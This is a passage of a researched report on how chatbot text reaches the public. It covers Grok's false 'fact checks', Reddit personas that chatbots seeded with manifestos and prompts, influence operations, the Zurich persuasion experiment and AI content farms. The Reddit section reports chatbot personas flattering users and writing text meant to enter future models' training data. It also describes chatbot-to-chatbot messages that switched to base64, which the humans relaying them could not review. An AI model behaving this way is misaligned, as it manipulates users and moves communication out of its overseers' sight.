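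In October 2025, Grok repeatedly told users that MSNBC's aerial footage of a "No Kings" protest in Boston dated from 2017. BBC Verify, quoted in The Alaska Current (2025), traced the claim to a proposed community note by "an experimental AI contributor". Volunteers had not approved the note, so it did not appear on the post, and its links did not support the claim. People then shared screenshots of the note and Grok's replies as proof that protesters had lied about the size of the crowd.

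Senator Ted Cruz made the same accusation to his followers. Jacobson and Tuquero (2025), in *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, confirmed that the footage was genuine, partly from similar views that four Boston-area stations aired that day. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* (2025) links Cruz's post to Grok's answers, but he may have got the claim elsewhere. The post is no longer on his account.

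After the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Grok named a Utah Democrat as the suspect. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) reports that the man was a 77-year-old retired banker who had been in Toronto. CBS News found ten Grok posts that misidentified the suspect. By the time Grok produced a correction, users were already circulating a wrong name and face. Pro-Kremlin sources also cited a Google AI summary as proof that Kirk had been on a Ukrainian list of enemies. NewsGuard found no evidence that he had been.

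Several other errors led people to doubt real images. AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* describes how Grok dated photos of a starving child in Gaza to 2016, and users then claimed that they came from Yemen. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* reports that in 2026 Grok also labelled a real photo of the Glasgow fire as AI-generated. Such errors give people a reason to dismiss a picture when they dislike what it shows.

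Fact-checkers write about answers that went wrong, so their reports, like viral screenshots, cannot give an error rate. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) has the opposite selection bias because it examines replies in which Grok cited Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service. Grok cited it 560 times in 17 languages by the 8 April ceasefire in the 2026 Iran war. Some of these replies correctly told users that footage of a missile strike on a school in Minab was genuine. Yet the AI Incident Database's *Gemini and Grok Reportedly Misidentified Authentic Minab School-Strike Graveyard Photo* records that both chatbots attributed a real photo of graves for the victims to disasters in other countries.

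### Texts that ask readers to pass them on

In 2025 some Reddit users began posting long manifestos that a chatbot had written in the voice of a supposedly conscious persona. Many also posted prompts designed to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through what she describes as hundreds, if not thousands, of possible accounts, mostly on Reddit, and recorded cases without AI assistance.

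In a typical case, a user, sometimes posting from a long-dormant account, reports having "awakened" ChatGPT. The user introduces the chatbot's persona in forums about AI sentience, writing a few lines and then posting its manifesto. Spirals, recursion and AI rights are common themes. The user then posts less about earlier interests, and the chatbot seems to write most of the account's comments. Many of the manifestos are explicitly meant to get into the training data of future models.

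Some users also carried messages between two chatbots by copying and pasting. In one exchange the messages switched to base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what they were posting. A person still passed on every message, but could not have reviewed the encoded ones without decoding them first.

Lopez gives no count of confirmed cases and no audience figures. If 5,000 accounts fitted the pattern, they would be one in 140,000 of the roughly 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in August 2025. Moderators of general forums removed such posts quickly, so most readers were probably in forums the users had set up themselves. The search could not find people who had similar conversations but posted nothing.

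Users may have posted chatbot output because they sincerely believed it. A commenter on Lopez's article argued that people who think a conscious being is in trouble will try to help it, and that "misguided altruism" describes this better than parasitism. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity motivated many of them, but thought the chatbots had also inflated their sense of importance. She added that a relationship can be harmful even if the person enters it willingly. She also observed that users often gave up after catching the chatbot in a blatant lie, which fits the commenter's explanation well.

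Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, may also have contributed. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April, mostly involving the model GPT-4o. She suspects an update on 27 March, because the rise began before the better-known sycophantic release in late April. Cases declined in August, when OpenAI temporarily withdrew GPT-4o. This timing suggests that the model played a role, but Lopez inferred the timing from posts she happened to find, and about half of the few prompts she tried still worked on GPT-4o's successor.

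The texts may also spread through selection, without the model intending it. Of the many texts that chatbots produce, those that persuade people to copy them will become the most common, whether or not their claims are true. In the branching process described earlier, a prompt that readers paste into their own chatbots can raise R, the average number of further relays. Another commenter favoured this view, and the first replied that it still leaves unexplained why people choose to copy these texts and not others. Copying also doesn't easily explain why some users were upset to find their own "insights" in strangers' posts. Lopez takes their surprise as a sign that the themes arose separately, which would suggest a common source in the model.

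Lopez also considers whether the personas pursue goals of their own, but thinks the harmful pattern most likely emerged without malice. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up by another writer, notes that discussion of these "parasites" had been mostly descriptive and asks what the comparison predicts.

### Faults that developers fixed after publication

Microsoft could examine its own records of Bing chats from the first day, while outsiders depended on what users posted. A full transcript is especially useful because it shows which messages led up to a failure and lets others try to reproduce it. In its notice, Microsoft credited user feedback for the cap and did not mention the press, but the timing suggests that the published transcripts at least hastened the cap.

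Google told NewsGuard that its summary about Kirk had violated company policies and that it was taking action. Grok began dating the Boston footage correctly after two days. Such corrections help people who ask later but do not change screenshots already in circulation.

Publicity is a poor guide to which faults matter most, because people post answers that amuse or alarm them. A reader has no reason to screenshot a wrong dose that sounds reasonable. To find such errors, a developer has to check a random sample of ordinary answers.

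## Generated posts from accounts run by people

Most chatbot text on social media probably appears in ordinary posts, rather than in screenshots or as examples of strange answers. For example, a sales manager asks a chatbot for a post about a conference, changes a phrase or two, and publishes it under their own name on LinkedIn (a social network for professional contacts). This is probably the most common kind of deliberate relay. The manager wants the text to be public and has had a chance to read it, so human mediation has worked as intended. Readers see a colleague's name and usually no sign that a machine wrote the post.

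Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, has measured how often people come across such posts. In April 2026 it released a browser extension that labels social media posts as the user scrolls past them. In July it published an analysis of 1,002,627 posts seen by users who had agreed to share their results, as PPC Land reports. Pangram counted each post once and left out those under 50 words, which give its detector too little text to judge. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reproduces the shares that the detector classed as entirely generated:

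| Platform | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Across the five platforms, about a quarter of the long posts were entirely generated. On every platform except Substack, long posts were more likely than short ones to be entirely generated, perhaps because few people bother to ask a chatbot for a quick remark.

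News reports on the study give different figures for X because they refer to different sets of posts. The 29% covers all posts over 250 words. Pangram also classed 23.9% of "articles", X's format for longer pieces, as entirely generated and another 22.9% as a mixture of human and generated text. The "nearly half" in some headlines is the sum of these two figures. The figure for X as a whole is only 10.0%, since most posts there are short.

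On Reddit, 11.6% of opening posts were AI-written, while 98.1% of replies were human. Even compared with a reply of the same length, an opening post was 5.25 times as likely to be AI-written. On LinkedIn the gap was small, and it reversed slightly once Pangram allowed for length. Replies made up 72% of what the extension scanned on Reddit, which lowers the site's overall AI-written share to 4.4%. Readers may see generated text more often than that, because everyone who opens a thread sees the opening post but many skip most of the replies.

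### How far to trust the figures

Pangram estimates that its detector wrongly flags 1 human text in 10,000, or about 100 posts in the whole collection. The company has a commercial interest in reporting a low error rate, and the related detector Open Pangram flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT. If Pangram's detector wrongly flagged 1% of human posts, LinkedIn's figure would fall only from 41% to about 40%, but Reddit's figure for short posts would fall from 3% to about 2%, because a third of the flagged posts there would be human-written. According to The Decoder, the detector probably recognises human text better than machine text, so all the figures could also be too low.

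A rival company, Originality.ai, used its own detector and judged 53.7% of long LinkedIn posts likely to be AI-written in January 2026. Its sample came from only 99 influential profiles, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but both companies found a lot of generated text on LinkedIn.

The volunteers are a bigger problem than the detector, because people who install an AI detector are not a random sample of social media users. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, argues in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that the results are a "lower bound", since these people are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but the results could also be too high, because people whose feeds are full of generated posts have more reason to install a detector.

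Pangram's data come closer to measuring exposure than a count of web pages does, because every post appeared on at least one person's screen. But the percentages are shares of posts rather than views, so a post seen by one volunteer counts as much as a post seen by a thousand.

### Generated posts under real names

beSpacific's *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* quotes Pangram, a company that compared platforms and concluded that people are "overwhelmingly willing" to let AI speak for them in professional settings tied to their real identity, and less willing on casual and anonymous platforms. This is surprising, since an anonymous account has no reputation to lose.

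The figures fit this conclusion, but the platforms differ in more than whether people use their real names. For years, LinkedIn offered an AI writing tool inside the box where users compose posts, so they did not have to copy the text from elsewhere. Many of Reddit's moderators are hostile to AI text, and the company deletes some of it, so the volunteers may never have seen some of the generated posts there. Real names also can't explain why the share of long posts that were entirely generated was three times as high on Medium as on Substack, since both host essays by named writers.

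The purpose of a post may matter more. People often write on LinkedIn to impress employers and clients, and someone who worries about clumsy English may use a chatbot precisely because their name is on the post.

Pangram's data suggest that concern for their reputation doesn't stop people from publishing generated text under their own names. A detector can't show whether that concern makes them review the text carefully, as some argue. They may check it for embarrassing mistakes, but a wrong statistic in a polished post may do their reputation no harm if nobody looks it up.

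### Reddit between 2022 and 2024

La Cava and colleagues provide an earlier baseline for Reddit. Their detector measures how predictable a text's wording is to a language model, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable. They analyzed only comments of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left about 9 million of the 38 million they had collected. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector put the probability at 99% or higher. Lowering that threshold to 95% doubled the estimated share of machine-written comments, so their data are better for comparing communities than for estimating the overall share.

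The share varied widely between communities. It peaked at 8.46% in r/teenagers in February 2023, and at 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.33% in r/askscience in July 2023. It never passed 1.28% in r/politics and was very low in forums about suicide and mental health. La Cava and colleagues suggest that people go to discussion forums to express their own views and so have less use for a chatbot there.

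The highest peak, in r/teenagers, is also the least certain, because the detector was already flagging some comments there before ChatGPT came out. The researchers read these comments and found repetitive text without punctuation, which they attribute to older text generators, but teenagers pasting the same line over and over might produce equally predictable text.

These results can't be compared with Pangram's to show a rise since 2024, because the two studies used different detectors, thresholds and samples. Pangram's volunteers also saw only what Reddit's moderators had left up.

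According to La Cava and colleagues, about 2% of active users produced all of the comments flagged as machine-written, and typically about a fifth of each such user's comments were flagged. This could fit many people each posting a few generated comments, rather than a handful of spammers. For example, if 100,000 people on a forum write 10 long comments each, and 2,000 of them use a chatbot for a fifth of theirs, those 2,000 post 4,000 generated comments, or two per person. None of them stands out by volume, and banning the ten busiest might achieve very little. However, the averages could hide a few much heavier users.

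At least on Reddit, a minority seem to have relayed chatbot text repeatedly while most people did not do it at all, so the picture of a billion people who each relay something occasionally needs some correction. The chance that someone posts a popular answer hardly changes. As calculated earlier, it is 63% if 10,000 recipients each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of posting the answer. It is also 63% if only 200 of them ever post chatbot text and each has a 1 in 200 chance of posting this answer. In the second case, whether a faulty answer reaches the public depends only on how carefully those 200 check it, because the other 9,800 never post chatbot text.

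Readers did not seem to mind the generated comments. La Cava and colleagues compared the net upvotes of machine-written and human comments in 102 cases, each covering one community in one month. They found no consistent difference in 76 cases. Machine-written comments did better in 25, ten of which were in a forum for relationship advice, and human comments did better in one, r/worldnews in June 2023. The researchers did not match comments by topic or by the author's popularity, either of which could explain some of the machine-written comments' advantage. Still, the results show little sign that voting keeps generated text from being seen.

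### Operators with many accounts

Some people post chatbot text through fake accounts. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* describes a case from a February 2026 OpenAI report in which six X accounts posted comments that matched a batch from a single ChatGPT account. The comments appeared to come from six unrelated people who agreed, but one operator had requested them all. Researchers call this kind of covert campaign an influence operation.

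OpenAI grades the reach of such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on things outsiders can observe (Nimmo, *The Breakout Scale*, 2020). A Category One campaign stays within one community on one platform. A Category Two campaign spreads to several communities on one platform, or to one community on several platforms. Higher categories require signs that the campaign has reached real audiences elsewhere, such as readers of established news media. Policy responses and calls to violence also affect the grade.

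In 2026, OpenAI reported on several campaigns. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* came out in June, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* in August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* on 8 October. The table separates the two parts of the Iranian campaign in the October report because they had very different results.

| Campaign | What operators generated | Where it appeared | Audience | Category |
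|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two from China (June) | Short comments and cartoons | X | Little or no visible engagement | One |
| Russian, for a supposed institute (August) | Promotional posts and replies | X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack, Telegram | Few views for a typical post; Telegram channels mostly had 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low Three |
| Iranian comments (October) | Batches of comments in English and Persian | Social media | Likes, views and replies in single or double digits | Two |
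| Iranian articles (October) | Edits to long articles, and emails offering them to editors | About a dozen news and comment sites | One site had nearly 2 million Facebook followers | Four |
| Russian, in Latin America (October) | Mainly internal reports; some fake documents and audio scripts | Social media and news outlets | Politicians in several countries commented | Five |

The pasted comments reached almost nobody, and many of the few reactions came from the Iranian operators' own accounts, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*. OpenAI found that most comments from an earlier operation, which tried to flood Facebook comment sections, got no replies, likes or shares. Unlike the sales manager on LinkedIn, a newly invented person has no friends or colleagues to read their posts, so a thousand ordinary users who each publish one generated post may reach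 more people than an operator with a thousand fake accounts.

The Iranian operators had more success when they published through outlets that already had an audience. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented bylines between July 2025 and October 2026. Human review did not reliably stop them. Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 of the articles and has since said it is strengthening its editorial checks, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Another of the fake authors posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site whose staff do not review such posts before they appear. Nobody has said how many of the 2 million Facebook followers saw an article, so that figure is only an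 upper limit on readership.

A high category does not mean that chatbot text reached a large audience. Local employees who did not know whom they were working for produced much of the research published by the Russian campaign's fake think tank, and the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In one of those reports, they said they had tricked schools in Peru into holding events featuring a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A Polish news report on one event prompted a member of the European Parliament to respond. People did most of that work, and they might have done it without a chatbot. The operators also looked for events they could falsely take credit for, so their reports are poor evidence of what they achieved.

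*The Breakout Scale* suits campaigns that try to go viral, but *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it is of limited use for others. An insult sent to a dissident, for example, has to reach only one reader. Accounts in the June report tried to get ChatGPT to write such insults, but the model refused to produce personal attacks. Reach also doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

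OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, which may be the clumsier ones, and it sees only what people do with its own models. But operators who request comments in bulk are easier to detect than ordinary users. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians' use of AI as a shortcut helped get them caught. Myers's *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* describes an OpenAI team that worked around the clock before the American midterm elections on prompts the company's software had flagged, but a request for one LinkedIn post would give such a team nothing to investigate.

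### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts passed as ordinary members, but unlike the operators above, the researchers were not trying to deceive the public for political gain, and they reviewed every comment before posting it. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains that they wanted to measure how persuasive language models were in a real debate because experts had warned that malicious actors could use the models to manipulate public opinion.

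The forum's original posters can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind or seriously challenges their view. The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Live Science reports that the researchers' draft described the AI comments as three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

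That is a large advantage, but the model may not account for all of it. Many people on the forum write a quick reply between other tasks, whereas a chatbot produces a full argument every time. A delta also records what a poster was willing to say in public that day, and nobody knows how many of the changed views lasted. Still, the result shows that comments nobody recognised as machine-written could persuade people who had asked for counterarguments. According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

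The forum's moderators told members about the experiment only after it had taken place. The researchers had not asked for members' consent, which is the focus of NPR's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025). They had also broken the forum's rule against AI comments. They replied that telling people would have made the study unfeasible, since users who know they are reading AI comments may respond differently. This is a real difficulty for research on persuasion and explains why the researchers wanted to hide the source, but it does not justify giving the forum's members no say.

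Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced that the company would pursue formal legal action against the university. The researchers then dropped the study.

The researchers behind the Reddit experiment defended it partly on the grounds of human review. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reprints a statement in which they said that they wrote none of the comments themselves but "manually reviewed each comment posted to ensure they were not harmful". According to press coverage reposted by Administrata, they thought this kept them within the rules against bots, because a human had reviewed and posted every comment. They had a point if a bot is defined narrowly as an account that posts without human involvement.

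Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, gave the researchers some credit for their review but still called the comments "slop", because nobody had asked for them and the researchers had not disclosed their source. A reviewer looking for harmful content might remove a threat or dangerous medical advice, but would pass a polite, well-argued comment even if its apparent author did not exist. Most of the objections were that the researchers had hidden the source of every comment from people who had not agreed to take part, which reviewing the comments one at a time could not have fixed.

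Reddit's automated filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the experiment's 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other people without telling the accounts' owners. The filters may have reacted to how the accounts behaved rather than to the content of their comments. On average, each account had posted only about three comments a week.

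## Websites that publish unreviewed chatbot text for advertising money

The owner of an AI content farm can publish thousands of articles a month without reading any of them, because software posts the model's text directly to the website. The Zurich researchers, by contrast, read every comment before they posted it.

The operators of one network of more than 200 sites accidentally showed how such sites work by leaving their prompts and settings in code that every visitor's browser downloads. Researchers at DoubleVerify, which checks for advertisers where their ads appear, described the network in March 2026 and call it AutoBait. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026) reprint the prompts and settings in *DV Exclusive*.

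### From a title to an advertisement

A fully automated content farm takes six steps to earn advertising money from a topic. A person may act at each step, but nobody has to read an article.

| Step | What a person may do | What that person looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing topics | Pick a subject area or a list of titles | Search and traffic figures |
| Generating text | Write a prompt once and reuse it | The prompt, perhaps a few test articles |
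| Adding a byline | Approve an invented author | A biography and a portrait |
| Publishing | Switch on automatic uploading | Nothing, unless something breaks |
| Selling advertising | Open an account with an ad seller | Revenue |
| Finding readers | Buy a site or address that already has visitors | Visitor numbers |

Operators choose topics that people already search for or read about. AdVon, a company that supplied product reviews to newspapers and magazines, targeted searches such as "best ab roller", according to Futurism's *Meet AdVon, the AI-Powered Content Monster Infecting the Media Industry*. Other sites rewrite the day's news. Journalists who tried to count one day's articles on National Today, a site run by a public relations agency, gave up at 300, as Realtid's *PR-byrå driver fejknyhetssajt* reports.

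AutoBait's operators wrote a single prompt for all their articles, with blanks for the title, the summary length and the number of slides. They told the model to put the most shocking points first and to stir up fear, anger or relief in every paragraph. Their sample headlines describe medical symptoms, such as a sore that won't heal. They asked for accurate questions in their quiz prompt but did not mention accuracy in the article prompt.

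Mistakes on National Today suggest that nobody there read the text before it went online. One article called a NASA astronaut "John Doe" and his late wife "Jane Doe", and others called a police chief and the governor of Iowa "Jane Doe".

Advertisers don't see the articles either. When a page opens, software offers its ad spaces in an automatic auction, and other software bids on behalf of advertisers. In October 2025, a content farm called News 24 falsely reported that Coca-Cola, which does not sponsor the Super Bowl, had threatened to cancel its sponsorship of the game. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found ads for Expedia and AT&T beside the story.

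Readers reach these sites through search engines, recommendation feeds and AI assistants. A new site has no readers, so AutoBait's operators reused web addresses that already had a history and some traffic. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that one was connected to a financial blogger who had died. According to *An AI 'News' Site Published 850,000 Fake Local Stories. Then It Vanished* (Bernstein, 2026), a marketing agency's blog post, ChatGPT also cited National Today's local news section, at least until Google removed the section from its index. People who asked ChatGPT about local news could then get one model's summary of another model's article, with no human reader in between.

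Starting one of these sites takes little work. Drew Chapin, who runs an image management firm in Philadelphia, admitted to owning 18 AI-powered news sites. He said he could make one in under 20 minutes with a $10 web address and a few AI tools, according to Futurism's *An Entire "Local Newspaper" Just Shut Down*. One of his sites, the South Florida Standard, had a staff of invented reporters. Its administrator first said the plan was to build up the site's standing in search engines and then sell it, so advertising is not the only way to make money from such a site.

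In the illustrative week described earlier, ordinary users posted 1 in every 1,000 chatbot outputs. At that rate, they would need to generate 5 million outputs to post as many texts as a content farm that generates 5,000 articles a month and publishes all of them. The farm's owner made a single decision to publish the articles, before any of them were generated.

### Counting the farms

NewsGuard publishes the best-known count of AI content farms. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, give four criteria that a site must meet:

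- AI clearly produces a substantial portion of its content.
- Strong evidence suggests that it publishes this content without significant human oversight.
- An average reader could assume that human writers or journalists produced it.
- The site does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

The last criterion would probably exclude We News, a Canadian site whose AI personas rewrote other outlets' stories. Global News' *AI ‘journalists’ start to appear in Canada* reports that the site clearly labelled its "journalists" as AI-generated.

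In 2023, NewsGuard's analysts searched the web for phrases that chatbots often produce, then used software to check whether a site's text was mostly generated, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. This method could find only sites that had left such phrases in their text. NewsGuard now uses Pangram's detector to flag sites with a lot of generated text, and its analysts then review the results to remove false positives.

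Even if the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written articles, it will almost never flag at least half of 20 articles from a human-written site, as long as its errors are independent. But a detector can't show whether anyone read the articles. Sadeghi and colleagues mention leftover chatbot error messages as evidence of poor oversight, but an owner can filter those out without reading the articles. NewsGuard's March 2026 announcement gives the same total as the tracker but omits the oversight criterion and lists only the other three, so it is unclear how much evidence about oversight each site needs.

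NewsGuard reported 49 sites in May 2023 and 125 a few weeks later, according to MediaPost's *AI-Generated News Sites More Than Double*. By March 2026, NewsGuard had found 3,006 and reported growth of 300 to 500 sites a month. The tracker's title on NewsGuard's *Reports* page gives a later count of 3,749. That page also lists briefings from August 2026, so the total apparently rose by about 740 in five or six months, well below the reported pace. Fewer new sites may have appeared, or NewsGuard may have been slow to update the total.

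Part of the long-term rise probably reflects better searching, because automated detection can cover many more sites than analysts searching for phrases by hand. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the problem, since NewsGuard sells its list to advertisers and Pangram sells its detector. Analysts' checks make widespread errors in the list less likely, but outsiders can't easily verify it without access to it.

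DeepSee classified 221,194 web addresses as "AI slop", up from 96,791 the year before, according to Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites*. That is about 60 times NewsGuard's later count. NewsGuard includes only news and information sites that readers could mistake for human work, so both totals can be right.

Neither total measures how many people read the sites. Press Gazette's *Dubious B2B sites suspected of using AI-generated reporters* describes three linked trade publications whose articles appear to be AI-generated. One of them, Warehouse Insider, had only 166 visits a month. Not all farms exist to make money. NewsGuard links 358 of the 3,006 sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation.

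A content farm with few readers can still start a rumour that spreads elsewhere. A site called CitizenWatchReport falsely claimed that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, and large social media accounts in the United States then shared it. Most people who saw it probably never visited the original site.

### Advertising requests and readers

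DoubleVerify also counts ad requests from pages with low-quality generated text. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that the monthly count rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. DoubleVerify sells a product that keeps ads off such pages, so it too benefits from concern about them.

One reader can generate many ad requests, because a page sends a request each time it tries to fill an ad space. The longest AutoBait articles had 56 slides with room for eight ads each, so someone who looked at every slide could trigger 448 requests, or more, because the ads changed every few seconds. If all the pages worked like that, fewer than 1.9 million complete readings would account for September's 834 million requests. If every page had a single ad that never changed, those requests would mean 834 million page views. The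 true figure is probably somewhere in between.

The rise in requests could also come partly from owners putting more ads on each page. However, DoubleVerify found that traffic to such sites quadrupled between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The number of sites rose more than fivefold over the same period, so average traffic per site fell by at least a fifth.

Real people saw most of the ads on these pages, unless bots (programs that load pages to collect advertising money) were unusually good at avoiding detection. EMarketer's *AI slop exposes a blind spot in programmatic advertising* (2026) summarises an analysis by two advertising industry groups and the company Fiducia. They classed only 0.05% of the traffic on such pages as invalid, compared with 0.32% on ordinary pages. The pages received between 1.3% and 2.4% of the open-web advertising spending that the groups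 measured.

### Brown Brothers Media

The brothers Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, whose company Brown Brothers Media is based in Singapore, built a much larger audience than most content farms have. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), an investigation for the technology site Futurism, found that the company bought established publications and filled them with generated articles, many thousands a month by the journalists' count. Former insiders told the journalists that the company had fired a large proportion of its writers in 2024 as it adopted generative AI.

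The publications included Space Daily, which covered space exploration; VegOut, a vegan food site; and Silicon Canals, which covered European start-ups. Brown Brothers Media bought Silicon Canals in 2025 for a six-figure sum. The announcement on Silicon Canals said the site's editorial focus would continue "uninterrupted" under the same editor-in-chief.

In 2025 Brown Brothers Media, which appeared to have about a dozen staff, claimed more than 50 million page views a month and credited Google's search engine and Discover, its feed of recommended articles. Similarweb, which estimates website traffic, put the network's average at 64.7 million visits a month over the past year, according to Ziua News' *Trei frați au construit un imperiu media bazat pe AI* (2026), a Romanian version of the investigation. This estimate suggests that the claim was realistic. It is almost 390,000 times the traffic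 of Warehouse Insider.

The journalists found more than 50 invented writers across the company's sites. Space Daily presented "Dr. James Whitfield" as a medical researcher at the European Space Agency, which has no record of employing him. Another site published mental health advice under the name "Rachel Vaughn". Her biography listed a master's degree that Trinity College Dublin says it does not offer, and her portrait was a stock photo.

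In a VegOut article, the invented "Jordan Cooper" claimed to have hidden four Apple tracking devices in plastic containers to see where his recycling went. The San Diego television station CBS8 had run almost the same test in 2024, with a very similar list of containers. The article did not mention CBS8, and several detectors classified its photo of a tracker in a bottle as AI-generated.

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a Space Daily article from April 2026 that opened with a chatbot's remark to its user, "Now I have all the verified sources I need." Anyone who had glanced at the page before publication would have seen it.

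Brown had told readers in an undated company statement, *Investing in Editorial Quality Across Our Network*, that "our writers are real people with real expertise" and that articles went through both automated and human review. When Futurism asked about the writers, he admitted that before May 2026 some bylines did not identify real people and some credentials were false. "That was wrong," he said. He said the company had stopped using those bylines in May and had begun to correct or remove old articles. The company also said that human editors now reviewed and approved articles before publication.

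Harrison Dupré and Christian doubted that much had changed. They still found articles that seemed to be fully generated, including personal essays, now under names such as "VegOut Editorial Team". Brown Brothers Media's own rules on pen names are also inconsistent. Its *Editorial Guidelines* state that pen names belong to real staff or freelancers, while its editorial framework also allows a pen name as an "editorial device" for personal essays, provided that the author page discloses it.

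A dozen people probably could not have reviewed so much text. If the company published 5,000 articles a month, and 12 employees each spent 160 hours a month only on reviewing, they would have 23 minutes per article. That is enough to read an article and look up a few claims, but it leaves no time to run the business.

Google gave the journalists only a general comment at first. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report in a 30 September follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, that Google's response changed after publication and that Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing, at least temporarily. Madata's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* reports that about two weeks after the investigation came out, the sites had vanished from Google News and did not appear even in searches for their exact names. In a policy updated on 19 October,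 Silicon Canals allows AI to produce "much of an initial draft" and promises that a team member approves every article.

Google could therefore end most of the exposure without anyone checking individual articles, but it apparently took lasting action only after Futurism published its investigation. It had done the same with Clickout Media, a British firm that bought news sites to promote online casinos and in some cases replaced their journalists with AI. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*, notes that losing their place in search effectively shut down some of those sites. Google then temporarily removed Press Gazette's exposé of the firm from its results because of a bogus copyright complaint.

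### Why owners cut review

AutoBait's operators paid about 4 cents to generate each slide, which had 50 to 70 words and a picture. A 500-word article would take about eight slides and cost 32 cents. A human writer might charge $15 for the same length. Marco Buscaglia, who compiled the false summer reading list, said that was the lowest rate he had seen.

The number of page views needed to cover an article's cost depends on advertising rates, which vary widely. Suppose the site's owner earns $5 per 1,000 page views, for example from five ads on each page at $1 per 1,000 ads shown. If a reviewer earns $15 an hour and takes 20 minutes to check an article, the review adds $5 to the article's cost.

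| 500-word article | Cost | Page views needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, not reviewed | $0.32 | 64 |
| Generated and reviewed | $5.32 | 1,064 |
| Human-written, not reviewed | $15.00 | 3,000 |
| Human-written and reviewed | $20.00 | 4,000 |

Review raises the cost of the human-written article by a third and that of the generated one almost 17-fold. A different advertising rate would change the number of page views needed to cover the cost, but not these proportions. When a model writes the text, review accounts for 94% of the cost, so an owner who wants to save money has little else to cut.

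AdVon seems to have replaced its writers with AI in stages. One writer told Futurism that the company first paid a few pennies per word for original reviews, then even less for polishing AI drafts, and finally let the writers go once the system could work without them. AdVon insisted that people had written the reviews it supplied to USA Today and Sports Illustrated.

Advertisers give website owners little reason to pay someone to check their text. They commonly measure whether an ad was visible and whether a person saw it, not whether the text beside it was true. EMarketer summarises an analysis in which 77.2% of ads on pages of low-quality generated text were visible, compared with 74.9% on ordinary pages.

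Most farm articles probably have small audiences, which makes review even harder to afford. If 1,000 generated articles get 200 page views each, they earn $1,000 under the same assumptions. They cost $320 without review, leaving a profit of $680. Reviewing them all would turn that into a loss of $4,320. The owner could review only the ten most popular articles for $50, but nobody knows which those are until many people have read them.

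A large network has less excuse for not reviewing its articles. At half a cent per page view, 50 million page views a month would bring Brown Brothers Media $250,000. Reviewing 5,000 articles would cost $25,000, a tenth of that. Its main expense may have been buying an audience. Even if Silicon Canals cost $100,000, the lowest six-figure price, it would take 20 million page views at the same rate to earn that back.

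Cost therefore explains the lack of review at small farms better than at Brown Brothers Media, although the real advertising rate may have been much lower. Ordinary fact-checking would also have missed part of the problem at Brown Brothers Media. VegOut ran personal essays about growing older under the name "Marlene Martin", an invented retired English teacher. A reviewer could have confirmed every outside fact in one of these essays without discovering that the author and her memories were made up.

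## How much published text is machine-written, and how much of it is read

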